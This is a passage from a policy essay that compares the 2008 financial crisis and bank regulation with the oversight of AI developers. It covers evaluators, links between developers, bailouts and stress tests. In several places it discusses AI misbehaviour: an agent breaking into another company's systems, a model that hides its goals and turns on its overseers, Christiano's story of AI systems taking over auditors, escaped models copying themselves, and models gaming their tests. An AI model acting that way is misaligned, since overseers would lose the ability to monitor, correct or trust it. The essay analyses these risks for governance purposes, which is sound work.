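Accenture will be a harder test. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture is also the largest customer for Anthropic's coding tool and that Anthropic will pay it directly. When Anthropic announced the partnership, it acknowledged that there are not yet any standards for what an embedded evaluator may see or must report. It has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

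### The case for relying on developers

The reasons bank regulators relied on firms' own models apply even more strongly to AI. A developer has the model's weights, training records and usage logs, and it employs many of the few people who can interpret them. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face told a conference in October that outside reviewers use inconsistent methods, which makes their results hard to compare. They may also test a model without the software that turns it into an agent, even though better software can let a weak model outperform a strong one. A government inspector with a checklist could easily miss more than the developer's own staff would.

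Rules that ignore what the developer knows can work very badly. European law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and California's law sets its threshold at 10²⁶. These limits are easy to check, as the old risk weights for mortgages were. But training methods keep improving, so a model just below a limit may be more dangerous than an older one well above it. A developer can also design a model to stay below the limit, as banks designed securities to qualify for a 20 per cent risk weight. The June export controls were even cruder, since they cut customers off from two models for almost three weeks.

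But regulators can rely on developers' knowledge without accepting their conclusions. The 1996 banking rules let a bank make its own forecast and raised its capital requirement if the forecast was wrong too often. An AI regulator could do something similar. If a developer predicted that its monitoring system would miss no more than 1 per cent of an agent's attempts to break the rules, an embedded evaluator could test this by planting 500 such attempts. Five misses would support the prediction, while 15 would be a good reason to impose stricter safeguards and to trust the developer's other estimates less.

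This would work for failures that are common or that evaluators can stage safely, but not for the catastrophes that most worry people like Hubinger and Amodei. Bank supervisors had the same difficulty with Basel II, which set capital for loans at a level meant to cover losses in all but one year out of a thousand. A supervisor could test a bank's daily VaR within a year, but would need many centuries of results to test the loan-loss estimate directly. AI evaluators have no settled test for loss of control, as Cotra points out, so even a fully independent evaluator with a legal right of access would for now rely largely on judgement.

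## How losses spread from mortgages to the whole system

Risk managers, rating agencies and supervisors all let mortgage losses build up inside the banks, but the losses were too small to explain the collapse by themselves. In *Some Reflections on the Crisis and the Policy Response*, Bernanke (2012), who chaired the Federal Reserve during the crisis, put outstanding subprime loans in 2007 at well under $1 trillion on the figures of the time, and the potential losses at hundreds of billions. He pointed out that world stock markets sometimes lose more than that in a day without obvious harm. The fall in dot-com shares a few years earlier had wiped out more than $8 trillion, but only a short, mild recession followed.

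Bernanke argues that many kinds of investors shared the dot-com losses, while the mortgage losses fell heavily on a few firms that had borrowed most of their money, much of it for very short periods.

### What a small loss does to a bank

Suppose a bank buys $100 of mortgage securities with $4 of its owners' money and $96 of borrowed money. If the securities lose 4 per cent of their value, they are worth just enough to repay the loans, and the owners have nothing left. Some firms could absorb even smaller losses. According to Guillén and Suárez (2010), in *The Global Crisis of 2007–2009*, Lehman Brothers, Bear Stearns and Morgan Stanley came to hold more than $30 of assets for each dollar of their owners' money, so a fall of little more than 3 per cent in the value of those assets would have wiped out that money.

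A smaller fall can also force the bank to sell securities. It started with $25 of securities for every dollar of its own money. A loss raises that ratio, so the bank has to sell if it wants to restore it or its lenders insist.

| | Securities | Loans | Owners' money |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $100 | $96 | $4 |
| Prices fall by 1% | $99 | $96 | $3 |
| Bank sells $24 of securities and repays lenders | $75 | $72 | $3 |
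| Prices fall by another 1% | $74.25 | $72 | $2.25 |
| Bank sells $18 more | $56.25 | $54 | $2.25 |

Two falls of 1 per cent have made the bank sell $42 of securities. If only one bank did this, prices would hardly move, but large banks owned similar securities, so they had to sell at the same time and to the same few buyers. Each round of sales lowered prices, which caused the next round and also hurt firms that had not sold anything.

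### Why lenders ran from sound banks

Investment banks raised much of their money through repo, the short-term secured loans that had also financed New Century. In a repo, the lender usually advances a little less than the securities are worth, and the difference is called a haircut. If a bank borrows $80 against securities worth $100, the haircut is 20 per cent. The haircut limits how much a bank can own:

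securities the bank can hold = owners' money ÷ haircut

With a 4 per cent haircut, the bank in the example can hold $100 of securities with its $4. If lenders raise the haircut to 10 per cent, it can hold only $40 and must sell the other $60, even though it has not yet lost anything. If it has to accept prices 7 per cent lower to sell quickly, it loses $4.20 and becomes insolvent. Lenders can therefore make a sound bank insolvent by raising the haircut on a mistaken suspicion that it is in trouble.

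The lenders' caution was reasonable. A lender charging 4 per cent a year earns about one cent for lending $100 overnight. Suppose one bank in ten is about to fail, nobody knows which, and the lender would lose $10 if its borrower failed. The expected loss on each loan is $1, about a hundred times the interest, so the lender should withdraw from all ten banks. Even a lender certain that a particular bank is sound may withdraw, because other lenders might do so first.

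Collateral was supposed to prevent this, but Bernanke explains that repo lenders did not want to end up with mortgage securities they would have to sell in a falling market. The banks could not easily reassure them either. Tests in 2009 showed that many of the largest American banks could not produce timely, accurate figures for their exposure to other firms.

### How broad the run on repo was

In *Securitized banking and the run on repo*, Gorton and Metrick (2012) argue that a run on the repo market was central to the crisis. Their index of average haircuts, which excludes loans against US government bonds, rose from zero in early 2007 to nearly 50 per cent in late 2008. They point out that in a $10 trillion repo market, an average haircut of 20 per cent would leave banks $2 trillion short.

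Gorton and Metrick also followed 392 securities and related assets, many of which had nothing to do with housing. The extra interest that investors demanded on the non-housing assets rose along with banks' reluctance to lend to one another, not with the fall in subprime prices. This suggests that fear about banks spread the crisis beyond housing, although they claim only a correlation.

Their haircut data came from one dealer's trades with other dealers. In *Repo Runs*, Copeland, Martin and Walker (2011) examined confidential records of tri-party repo, in which a clearing bank looks after the collateral. Tri-party repo made up about 40 per cent of dealers' repo borrowing in mid-2008. Haircuts there on the riskiest collateral rose only from 5 to 7 per cent, and most borrowers kept their funding. Lehman's funding, however, fell steeply in the days before its bankruptcy, which suggests that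 tri-party lenders tend to leave a troubled firm abruptly instead of asking it for more collateral.

Krishnamurthy, Nagel and Orlov (2014), in *Sizing Up Repo*, found that the run on asset-backed commercial paper was bigger than the run on repo. Between mid-2007 and mid-2009, short-term funding for privately issued asset-backed securities shrank by $1.4 trillion. Asset-backed commercial paper accounted for $662 billion of that, and repo from money-market funds and securities lenders for only $182 billion. Banks had set up separate companies that sold commercial paper, a short-term IOU, to investors and used the money to buy long-term securities. The banks had usually promised to support these companies if investors stopped lending. When investors did stop, those that had promised support had to provide it. The fall in repo was small overall, but it hit four important firms hardest: Goldman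 Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Merrill Lynch and Citigroup.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues had no data on bilateral repo, which the two sides arrange without a clearing bank. Gorton, Metrick and Ross (2020), in *Who Ran on Repo?*, replied that most of the run took place there. They calculated that net repo lending to American banks and dealers fell by $914 billion, or more than half, between mid-2007 and early 2009. Money-market funds increased their lending. Most of the fall came from foreign lenders and from a line in the official accounts called "statistical discrepancy", which covers borrowing that statisticians could not match to a lender. That line dropped from $632 billion to $63 billion. Gorton and his co-authors think that hedge funds and other unregulated lenders accounted for much of the discrepancy.

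That inference is open to question. In *Interpreting Repo Statistics in the Flow of Funds Accounts*, Krishnamurthy and Nagel (2013) had already argued that much of the discrepancy was an accounting error, because the statisticians had not subtracted some firms' lending from their borrowing. The discrepancy was larger in the data they used, so their objection may apply less to the later figures. Some independent evidence does support a bilateral run. In *The Run on Repo and the Fed's Response*, Gorton, Laarits and Metrick (2018) found that when private lenders raised the haircut on a type of security, banks became more likely to take that type to the Federal Reserve's emergency lending programmes.

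Both sides agree that a run by short-term lenders did great damage, but they disagree about which lenders ran. They may never settle this, because nobody collected complete records of bilateral repo. Supervisors at the time could not see these lending links either.

### Was it a normal accident?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, so small faults can combine in ways nobody foresaw. They are also tightly coupled, with so little slack that one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. Extra safeguards may not help, because they add to the complexity. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

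The financial system of 2007 seems to fit this description well. Guillén and Suárez argue that CDOs and similar products made it too complex for anyone to understand as a whole, and that heavy borrowing removed the slack. Many of the new products also had no central market, so their owners could not sell them quickly. *A normal accident analysis of the mortgage meltdown* (Palmer and Maher, 2010) reaches a similar conclusion, though it also considers the role of wrongdoing.

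Perrow himself disagreed that the crisis was a normal accident, in which everyone tries hard to be safe and the system fails anyway. In *The meltdown was not an accident* (2010), he says that leading financiers knew they were endangering their firms, their clients and the public, and rewrote the rules to suit themselves. In his view, complexity and tight coupling only made deception easier and the consequences worse. *Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012) adds that risk assessors, government agencies and investors such as Warren Buffett had warned of the danger for years.

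Perrow is right that the banks were not trying hard to be safe, as Lehman's treatment of its risk limits shows. But mortgage managers bought bigger houses and chief executives held on to their shares, which is evidence against his claim that financiers were fully aware of the danger. Many seem to have been careless because they thought the risk was small, which is neither a normal accident nor a knowing gamble.

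The disagreement matters because the two explanations call for different ways to prevent another crisis. If the system was at fault, replacing reckless executives with careful ones would not be enough. Guillén and Suárez would let finance stay complex but make firms borrow less and trade derivatives in a transparent market. They also consider the reverse, keeping firms smaller and simpler but letting them borrow more. If the executives were at fault, governments need to limit their power and penalise recklessness, since people who profit from a risky system will find ways round a safer design. Perrow prefers to divide systems into modules, so a failure in one part stays there, and to abandon dangerous systems that cannot be divided.

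More slack would have helped whether greed or bad luck caused the losses. A bank with $15 of its own money behind $100 of securities can survive a 4 per cent fall in their value. For AI agents, slack could mean a delay before an agent takes an irreversible action, or a network that engineers can quickly disconnect. Developers have a commercial reason to remove both, because customers pay for agents that work fast and without supervision.

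### What connects one AI developer to another

Bank supervisors now measure how closely banks are connected by looking at their loans to each other and the assets they own in common. Mehta proposes tracking similar connections between AI developers. The left column of this table lists Mehta's connections, and the right column illustrates how each could turn one failure into several.

| Link between developers | How a failure could spread |
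|---|---|
| Similar model designs, or models built from the same earlier one | A trick that defeats one model's safeguards works on the others |
| Overlapping training data | Text that someone planted on the web teaches several models the same bad behaviour |
| The same chip and cloud suppliers | A break-in at one supplier exposes several developers' models |
| The same tests and agent software | A dangerous ability that the tests miss gets past everyone |
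| The same outside tools | One corrupted software package reaches every developer that installs it |
| Staff who move between companies | Developers come to share the same mistaken assumptions |

Most of these links resemble the banks' similar holdings in that they make several developers likely to fail for the same reason, without any of them harming another. Mehta wants a government coordinator to watch for signs of this, such as the same kind of trick working on models from two or more developers within a reporting period. A single developer could easily miss the pattern because it sees only its own reports.

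AI agents add a more direct link between companies, which is missing from the list. An agent can break into another company's systems, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. If an agent got into another AI developer's systems, it could steal a model or tamper with its training, and that developer could then fail even if its own methods were sound.

AI seems to have no close equivalent of a bank run. After Lehman failed, lenders pulled out of other banks, which weakened them. If a rival's accident drove customers away from a careful AI developer, the developer would lose money and might eventually spend less on safety, but its model would not suddenly become dangerous. Mehta notes that AI also lacks a market in which trading partners constantly reassess how risky a company is. So AI is less exposed to panic than banking was, but it also has fewer early warnings.

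Nobody knows how strong any of these links are. Mehta acknowledges that the measurements don't exist yet and that bank supervisors needed decades of reporting before they could make their own measurements.

### Whether one failure would be enough

Mehta describes two ways advanced AI could end in disaster. In the first, which is fairly close to 2008, competitive pressure drives several developers to build ever larger models, and their connected systems push one another forward faster than governments can respond. In the second, a single model has goals that differ from what its developer intended. It quietly gains abilities and influence, then turns against its overseers once they relax.

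The single-model story has no real equivalent in the financial crisis. The financial system carried on after New Century went bankrupt, and it could probably have absorbed the loss of Lehman too if the rest of the system had been strong. Lehman's failure was catastrophic because other large firms had made the same bets and relied on the same nervous lenders.

This difference changes how links between developers affect the risk. Suppose five developers each have a 10 per cent chance of a serious failure.

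| Chance of disaster | Failures are independent | Developers always fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster requires at least three failures | 0.9% | 10% |
| Disaster requires only one failure | 41% | 10% |

If a disaster requires several failures, as in finance, regulators should try to make developers less alike. If one failure is enough, doing so could raise the risk, just as five lenders with different methods gave a bad borrower five chances. Making each developer safer helps in both cases. If failures are independent, halving each developer's chance of failure cuts the risk of disaster by about 86 per cent when three failures are necessary and by about 45 per cent when one is. The table doesn't cover attacks by one developer's agents on another developer, because these add failures that would not otherwise have happened.

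It is far from certain that one escaped model could take over. It would face security teams, cloud companies that could shut down its computers, and other developers' models working for the defenders. All of these defences would have to fail as well, which makes the scenario more like 2008. They would be weakest if the escaped model were far more capable than its rivals, or if the rivals' models had similar faults and did not resist it. A single model can also run as thousands of copies with identical weights, so if one copy would turn against its users in some situation, the others probably would too. One developer could therefore cause the kind of simultaneous failure that involved many firms in the financial crisis.

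Deliberate misuse is a clearer case in which one developer's failure is enough. Someone who wants help making a biological weapon can try every model and use the one with the weakest safeguards. Similarly, a thief needs to steal only one developer's weights.

Other AI risks are closer to the banking pattern. If thousands of businesses relied on a few models, a shared fault could halt work at many of them on the same day. Financial authorities also already worry that similar trading systems could all sell at once.

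*Another (outer) alignment failure story*, published by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in 2021, describes a slower version. AI systems run factories, investments, audits and armies that people no longer understand, so people judge the systems by results. Whenever something goes wrong, people penalise the AI involved and add more cameras and auditors, most of them also automated. This works for years, but the systems have learned to make sure that nobody reports a problem. Eventually they take over the cameras and the auditors, and the reports stay perfect. Every company has trained its systems towards the same measure of success, so no single company causes the disaster. Christiano wrote that the story assumed both a harder technical problem and a more competent society than he expected.

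According to Bernanke, supervisors before 2008 concentrated on individual firms, and nobody had the authority to limit risks that came from firms acting alike. Mehta sees the same gap in AI, where most existing proposals deal with one model or one release at a time. The gap is real for shared faults and for a world like Christiano's. But close supervision of each developer is more urgent when a single model could do irreparable harm alone, and Mehta's own safeguard for that case is to test each model's robustness before release.

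## Bailouts, recovery and reform

Governments ended the panic within about six months of Lehman's failure. Whether that success is encouraging for AI depends on why the rescue worked.

### How the rescue worked

Suppose a bank owes $92 and holds mortgage securities that will pay $97 over the next few years. During a panic, buyers offer only $85 for them. If all the bank's lenders want their money at once, it has to sell and ends up $7 short, although it could have paid everyone by waiting. A central bank can prevent this by lending the bank $92. The bank pays off its other lenders, collects the $97, repays the central bank and keeps $5, less interest.

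The Federal Reserve's emergency lending potentially put trillions of dollars at risk, but *The financial crisis bailouts* (Lucas, 2019) found little subsidy in it. Some programmes made only short-term loans against plenty of collateral. On some of the riskier deals, the first losses would have fallen on the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), the $700 billion rescue that Congress approved in October 2008.

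Guarantees can cost even less, because lenders who feel safe don't withdraw their money. In October 2008 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, raised its limit from $100,000 to $250,000. A month later it offered banks unlimited cover for transaction accounts, the kind businesses use to pay wages. The Treasury also promised to cover up to $5 billion of losses on Citigroup's assets, but it never had to pay because those losses didn't occur.

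Loans and guarantees cannot repair a bank that owes more than its assets will ever pay. If the securities in the example turn out to be worth $90, the bank is $2 short however long it waits. If the government puts in $6 of capital, the bank's assets exceed its debts by $4. The Treasury did this under TARP by buying preferred shares, which pay a fixed dividend, along with rights to buy ordinary shares later. It put $205 billion into banks through its main programme, another $40 billion into Citigroup and Bank of America, and $68 billion into AIG.

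Lenders still could not tell which banks were sound. In early 2009 the Federal Reserve estimated how much each of the 19 largest banks would lose in a deeper recession, and in May it published the results. Ten of them needed more capital, about $75 billion in all. Bernanke later described these first stress tests as a turning point.

These measures worked because the houses behind the loans were still standing and most borrowers were still paying. The Federal Reserve could create as many dollars as it needed, and each month without another big failure gave lenders a reason to lend again. Chatham House, a London think tank, adds that the institutions needed for a rescue already existed. Central banks and finance ministries had legal powers and expert staff, and they broadly understood how the panic was spreading. The major economies were all suffering at once, so their interests aligned.

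### What it cost

In its final report on TARP, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2024) calculated that the government paid out $444 billion and lost $31 billion of it, which makes the bailouts look cheaper than other estimates do. Support for financial institutions made a net gain of $9 billion, despite a $15 billion loss on AIG. The losses came mainly from help for homeowners, which cost $31 billion because most of it was grants, and from support for the car industry, which lost $12 billion.

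The published version of Lucas's *Measuring the Cost of Bailouts* (2019) puts the cost of all the American rescues at $498 billion, or 3.5 per cent of GDP in 2009. This differs from narrower estimates partly because Lucas counts more programmes, including Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac at $311 billion and the Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages, at $60 billion. Lucas also uses a different method of counting, which puts the cost of TARP alone at $90 billion.

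Suppose the Treasury pays $100 for shares in a failing bank that have an even chance of ending up worth $120 or $40. The shares are worth $80 on average, so the Treasury has given away $20. If the bank recovers, the accounts will show a $20 profit, even though no private investor would have paid $100 for the shares. Lucas measures such gifts at the time of the rescue, and adds an amount because the losses would have come when taxpayers could least afford them.

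Lucas's figure is a better guide than the CBO's to whether a rescue is worth attempting, because the CBO's reflects what the government got back, which nobody knows in advance. In April 2009 the CBO expected TARP to cost $356 billion, according to *CBO's Latest Estimate of TARP*, from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget. The final cost was near the low end of what officials had thought possible.

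The damage to the economy was much larger than either figure. By the end of 2017 American output was about 12 per cent below its pre-crisis path. *The Financial Crisis at 10* (Barnichon, Matthes and Ziegenbein, 2018) attributes about 7 points of that gap to the crisis. The estimate comes from a statistical model fitted to the years from 1973 to 2006, with the extra interest that companies paid to borrow as a measure of financial stress. When the model was run without the shocks of 2007 and 2008, the gap was only about 5 per cent. Output per person was about $50,000 in 2007, so a 7 per cent loss is $3,500 per person a year. If that loss is permanent, its present value is $70,000 at a discount rate of 5 per cent.

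The CBO attributed much of the shortfall to slower trends that began before the recession, and the loss may not be permanent. But even if the crisis caused only half of the 7-point shortfall, the economy was losing about as much each year as Lucas's estimate of the bailouts' total cost. Nearly 9 million Americans also lost their jobs and 10 million lost their homes, according to figures collected in the Vanderbilt University report *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026).

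Economies usually recover slowly from banking crises. *Recovery from Financial Crises* (Reinhart and Rogoff, 2014) examined 100 of them and counted the years until income per person returned to its earlier peak. The average was about eight years and the median six and a half. In 43 of the 100, the economy shrank again before it had recovered. Of the 12 countries with severe crises in 2007 and 2008, only Germany and the United States had recovered by 2013. The United States took six years to make up a fall of about 5 per cent.

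Counting the years from the peak mixes the depth of a slump with the speed of the recovery. At 2 per cent growth a year, an economy needs more than six years to make up a 12 per cent fall but only two to make up a 4 per cent one. Banking crises may therefore cause deep recessions rather than unusually slow recoveries, though people who have lost their jobs wait just as long whichever is the cause.

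Government debt rises too. In the major crises since the Second World War, it grew by an average of 86 per cent after adjusting for inflation. Reinhart and Rogoff's *The Aftermath of Financial Crises* (2009) attributes this mainly to lost tax revenue, and much less to the cost of bailouts.

### Did banks take risks because they expected a rescue?

Expecting a rescue can encourage risk-taking even if no banker plans to fail. Suppose lenders think a bank has a 2 per cent chance of failing each year, and that they would lose half their money if it did. They need an extra percentage point of interest to cover that risk. If they think the government would protect them four times out of five, they need only 0.2 points. A bank with $500 billion of debt then saves $4 billion a year, and it has little reason to be careful because its lenders hardly charge for risk.

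According to Lucas, the biggest direct beneficiaries of the bailouts were the creditors of large institutions, above all of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, while most shareholders lost nearly everything. Shareholders had gained earlier, when the prospect of a rescue made it cheap for the institutions to borrow.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are the clearest case of moral hazard, since investors had long assumed that the government would back them. Moral hazard explains less about other firms. New Century had no reason to expect a rescue, and UBS thought its CDO tranches were safe. The help for Bear Stearns in March 2008 may have persuaded Lehman's lenders to stay longer than they should have, but it can't explain Lehman's purchase of Archstone the year before. Expected rescues probably let banks borrow too much and too cheaply, but were probably not the main reason banks bought bad mortgages.

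The panic got much worse when the government let Lehman fail instead of bailing it out. Reformers therefore wanted banks that were less likely to fail and easier to close.

### The reforms

The Basel Committee's new agreement, Basel III, raised the minimum for the highest-quality capital from 2 to 4.5 per cent of risk-weighted assets and added a buffer of 2.5 per cent. The largest and most connected banks must hold more capital. Supervisors score each bank, and a high enough score automatically brings stricter supervision and an extra capital requirement.

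The Dodd-Frank Act made stress tests routine in the United States. The Federal Reserve imagines a severe recession and uses its own models to estimate each bank's losses. A bank that starts with capital of 10 per cent and loses 4 percentage points ends with 6 per cent. The Federal Reserve long kept its models secret so that banks could not design their portfolios around them. In 2014 it rejected Citigroup's plan to pay more to shareholders.

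Large banks must also write resolution plans, or "living wills", which explain how they could be wound down without a bailout. The biggest must issue long-term debt that regulators can write down in a crisis, so that investors bear the losses.

Another reform limits how much banks can gain by underestimating risk in their internal models. Since 2017 the international standard has set a floor for the total risk-weighted assets a bank calculates with its own models, at 72.5 per cent of the total from the regulators' standard formula. If the formula gives $100 billion and the bank's model gives $50 billion, the bank must use $72.5 billion. At a capital ratio of 8 per cent, it needs $5.8 billion of capital instead of $4 billion. An optimistic model can still reduce the bank's capital requirement, but only down to the floor.

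*Lenny Mendonca & Martin Neil Baily see looming worker displacement* (Mendonca and Baily, 2026) calls the reforms a success, citing a sharp fall in bank failures. But failures usually fall once a crisis is over, so this is weak evidence.

### 2023 and the loosening of the rules

The bank failures of 2023 are a better test. Silicon Valley Bank had bought long-term bonds when interest rates were very low. A ten-year bond paying 1.5 per cent loses about a fifth of its value if rates rise to 4 per cent, and in 2022 rates rose about that much. Most of the bank's deposits were above the insurance limit, and in March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion in one day.

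Congress had loosened the rules in 2018, so that the strictest ones applied automatically only to banks with at least $250 billion in assets, up from $50 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had a little over $200 billion. In its own review, the Federal Reserve blamed this loosening, slow supervisors and the bank's managers. A full stress test might have missed the problem anyway, because interest rates fell in the main scenarios used at the time.

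The damage stayed limited, and Paech is right that the response was more orderly than in 2008. But officials decided over a weekend to protect every deposit at two failed banks, including those above the insurance limit, and later charged other banks for this. In the same month, Switzerland arranged the sale of Credit Suisse to UBS with large public guarantees instead of using the bank's resolution plan. The reforms had made the system stronger, but officials still didn't trust them enough to let depositors take losses or put a global bank through resolution.

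In the speech *Booms and Busts and the Regulatory Cycle* (Barr, 2025), a Federal Reserve governor argued that regulation usually weakens during booms, either because rules are relaxed or because they fail to keep up with the market. In the 1920s, banks entered new businesses without holding more capital. In the 1980s, Congress and regulators relaxed the rules for struggling savings institutions, which then took bigger risks, and the clean-up cost $160 billion. Barr blamed short memories, lobbying and regulators' reluctance to restrain useful innovations. He helped write the Dodd-Frank Act and was defending it in the speech, but his examples are well documented.

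Events since then fit the pattern. In March 2026 American regulators withdrew their 2023 plan for completing Basel III and proposed another. The R Street Institute welcomed the change in *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). More than eight years after the international agreement, the new plan had no start date (Bautzer and Wilkes, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, 2026).

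Stress tests are changing too. In June the largest banks lost less capital in the test than in any year since 2020, but the Federal Reserve left their capital requirements unchanged while it redesigned the test (Campbell, *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*, 2026). On 30 September the Federal Reserve (2026) finished the redesign, which it said would make the test more transparent and the requirements less volatile. Every year it will invite public comment on its scenarios and models, and it will average each bank's results over two years (Campbell, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, 2026).

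Regulators have good reason to publish their stress-test models, since outsiders may find mistakes in them. But a bank that knows the model can buy assets whose risks the model underestimates, much as an AI developer can train towards a published test.

### Rescuing a bankrupt AI company

A government could rescue an AI developer that ran out of money much as it would rescue a bank. The data centres, staff and models would still exist, and the Treasury could lend to the company, guarantee its debts or buy its shares.

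Ramzanali explains why this might become necessary. Five large technology companies expected to invest about $700 billion in 2026, mostly in data centres. Analysts at J.P. Morgan thought the industry would need $650 billion of revenue a year to justify its plans. In 2025, OpenAI had revenue of $13 billion and Anthropic had $4 billion. Revenue has grown quickly since then. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's at an annual rate of about $50 billion in late November 2026, still far below what the industry would need.

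Chipmakers and cloud companies own shares in the AI developers that buy from them, and some of the debt sits in separate companies or with private lenders who invest pension money. Ramzanali thinks a crash could therefore spread as the 2008 crash did. That is possible, although the largest investors, unlike Lehman, have a lot of their own cash.

The argument over bailouts began in November 2025, when OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal "backstop" for the debt on its data centres. She soon withdrew the word, and Altman said OpenAI did not want government guarantees. This did not reassure campaigners, and The People United's *No Bailouts for the AI Billionaires* also complains that OpenAI asked the White House for tax credits and loans and offered the government a stake in the company.

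In *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment* (2026), Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis drew on the politics of 2008 to urge Democrats to refuse any rescue. The campaign group behind that article repeated the call in November in *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026). In *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* (2026), Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer said that help was already arriving through a bill on construction permits.

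Ruling out bailouts in advance is meant to prevent moral hazard, because investors who expect no rescue should lend more carefully. But investors may not believe the promise, since a government facing another collapse like Lehman's would be under great pressure to break it.

Ramzanali also opposes a bailout but wants the public to receive shares if one happens. Trump told reporters in June that a partnership with AI companies "would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). Shares would let taxpayers gain from a recovery, as they did from TARP, but would also give the government a financial interest in the products it is supposed to regulate.

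These are mainly financial questions, but they affect safety in two ways. Cheap borrowing would let developers race faster, and if a developer failed, its creditors might sell its model weights to the highest bidder. A living will for an AI company could settle in advance who takes control of the weights and who keeps them secure.

### Harm that money cannot reverse

The most serious AI accidents lack most of what made the financial rescue possible.

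| What goes wrong | What a rescuer could do | Whether waiting helps |
|---|---|---|
| A developer goes bankrupt | Lend money or buy shares | Yes, if demand for AI recovers |
| Someone steals a model's weights | Pursue the thief, but not recall every copy | A little, as the model ages and defences improve |
| Someone uses AI to make and release a pathogen | Develop vaccines and treatments | No, until they are ready |
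| A model escapes its developer's control | Shut down the computers it uses, if people can find them all | Probably not, since it could copy itself |

A central bank could do little in any of the cases in the last three rows, although people could still act. Vaccines eventually cut the death rate from COVID-19 sharply, but the pandemic had by then lasted about a year, and Chatham House cites estimates of 19 to 36 million excess deaths. The Federal Reserve could create dollars within hours, but nobody can produce vaccine doses or train security engineers nearly that fast.

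Mehta accepts this as one of four limits to the banking analogy, all of them serious for a proposal that copies bank rules.

One difference between banks and AI developers is that a bank's assets must equal its debts plus its owners' equity, and an auditor can check a loan by asking the borrower. AI models have no equivalent accounting identity, so a developer that understates what its model can do creates no discrepancy in its books.

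The second limit is that no market puts a price on the danger from AI. When lenders doubted a bank, they charged it more, and supervisors could see that. But market prices gave little warning of the crisis. Before 2007, securities that later became almost worthless were trading near their full value, so this limit matters less than it seems. Once an AI company's shares trade publicly, their price will mostly reflect expected profits, and much of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people.

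The third difference is that AI abilities can change within weeks or months, while credit booms last for years. Negotiators worked on Basel II from 1999 to 2004, and countries were still introducing it when the crisis came. An AI rule developed at that pace would be obsolete before it took effect.

The fourth limit, the missing backstop, makes the other three worse. When bank regulators measured risk badly and acted slowly, somebody could still step in afterwards. If nobody can do that after an AI failure, the rules have to work the first time.

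### Learning from smaller failures

People who expect regulators to learn from failure can reply that small accidents are usually more common than large ones, so regulators will probably learn from a small one first.

The reply can be put in numbers. Suppose that small accidents are k times as common as catastrophes, and that each has a probability r of leading to a reform that prevents the catastrophe. If both occur at random, the chance that the reform comes first is:

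kr / (kr + 1)

If there are ten small accidents for every catastrophe and each small accident leads to reform, the chance that reform comes before the first catastrophe is 91 per cent. If only one small accident in five leads to reform, the chance falls to 67 per cent. It would fall further if models became more dangerous over time, because catastrophes would become more common relative to small accidents.

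Chatham House gives examples of governments learning from disasters and failing to learn from them. In 2017 the malicious software WannaCry locked more than 200,000 computers within a day, costing Britain's health service £92 million and the world about $8 billion. Britain then reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally because no institution was responsible for reform. COVID-19 did far more harm and still produced few lasting international arrangements, partly because governments disputed its origin and blamed one another. How much governments learn seems to depend less on the size of a disaster than on whether they agree about its cause and have somebody ready to act.

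The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was the kind of small accident governments could learn from, since its cause was clear and nobody was hurt. But the White House accord that followed is voluntary, so governments have so far learned less from the attack than Britain did from WannaCry.

A reform may also prevent only the kind of failure that prompted it. After the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, new rules tightened capital and accounting requirements for banks, but the 2008 crisis developed partly at mortgage lenders and investment banks that those rules barely covered. Similarly, AI developers who learn to catch one kind of escaping agent may be no better prepared for a more capable agent that hides what it is doing.

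Small accidents are therefore an advantage, but only for people who have prepared to use them. Chatham House recommends building up AI safety institutes and agreeing on international procedures now, because governments in a crisis mostly use the institutions they already have.

### Buffers and stress tests for AI

Mehta's proposal adapts capital requirements by replacing money with precautions. A developer with a riskier model would have to spend more on safety, undergo more independent audits, isolate the model from networks or release it more slowly. The size of this buffer would depend partly on the compute-based measure described earlier and partly on a score for how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure from testers.

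A literal capital requirement would do less. If OpenAI had to set aside a fifth of $50 billion in revenue, that $10 billion would roughly cover the damage from another cyberattack like WannaCry, but not from a pandemic. The requirement would still give the company a reason to reduce its risks, if anyone could measure them well enough to set the amount.

Developers would want to score their own models as harmless. To limit this, Mehta proposes a floor modelled on the 72.5 per cent floor in banking. Regulators would publish a standard table for scoring features such as a model's autonomy, and developers would disclose both their own score and the standard one. If this floor were also 72.5 per cent, a developer whose model scored 0.8 on the standard table could not claim less than 0.58. The floor would limit how far developers could understate their scores, but it would still depend on a good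 table, and the old 20 per cent weight for triple-A securities shows how much harm a bad one can do.

Basel III also lets regulators demand extra capital when lending grows unusually fast. Mehta would tighten AI rules when abilities surge and relax them when progress slows, partly because rules that sometimes relax may last longer politically. The timing looks difficult because governments are, if Barr is right, least willing to restrain an industry during a boom, and because developers that saw a tighter rule coming might rush or hide their progress. To reduce that temptation, Mehta would raise requirements gradually and impose immediate restrictions only when a model fails a test for a dangerous ability.

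Stress tests might transfer more easily, because they can examine a company as well as its models. In Mehta's exercises, one team would play, for example, an insider stealing a model or an attacker corrupting its training, while another team tried to respond. Observers would measure how long the attacker went unnoticed and how quickly the right people acted. A model that recognises a test can still distort its own evaluation, but it could less easily distort measurements of how quickly a security team responds.

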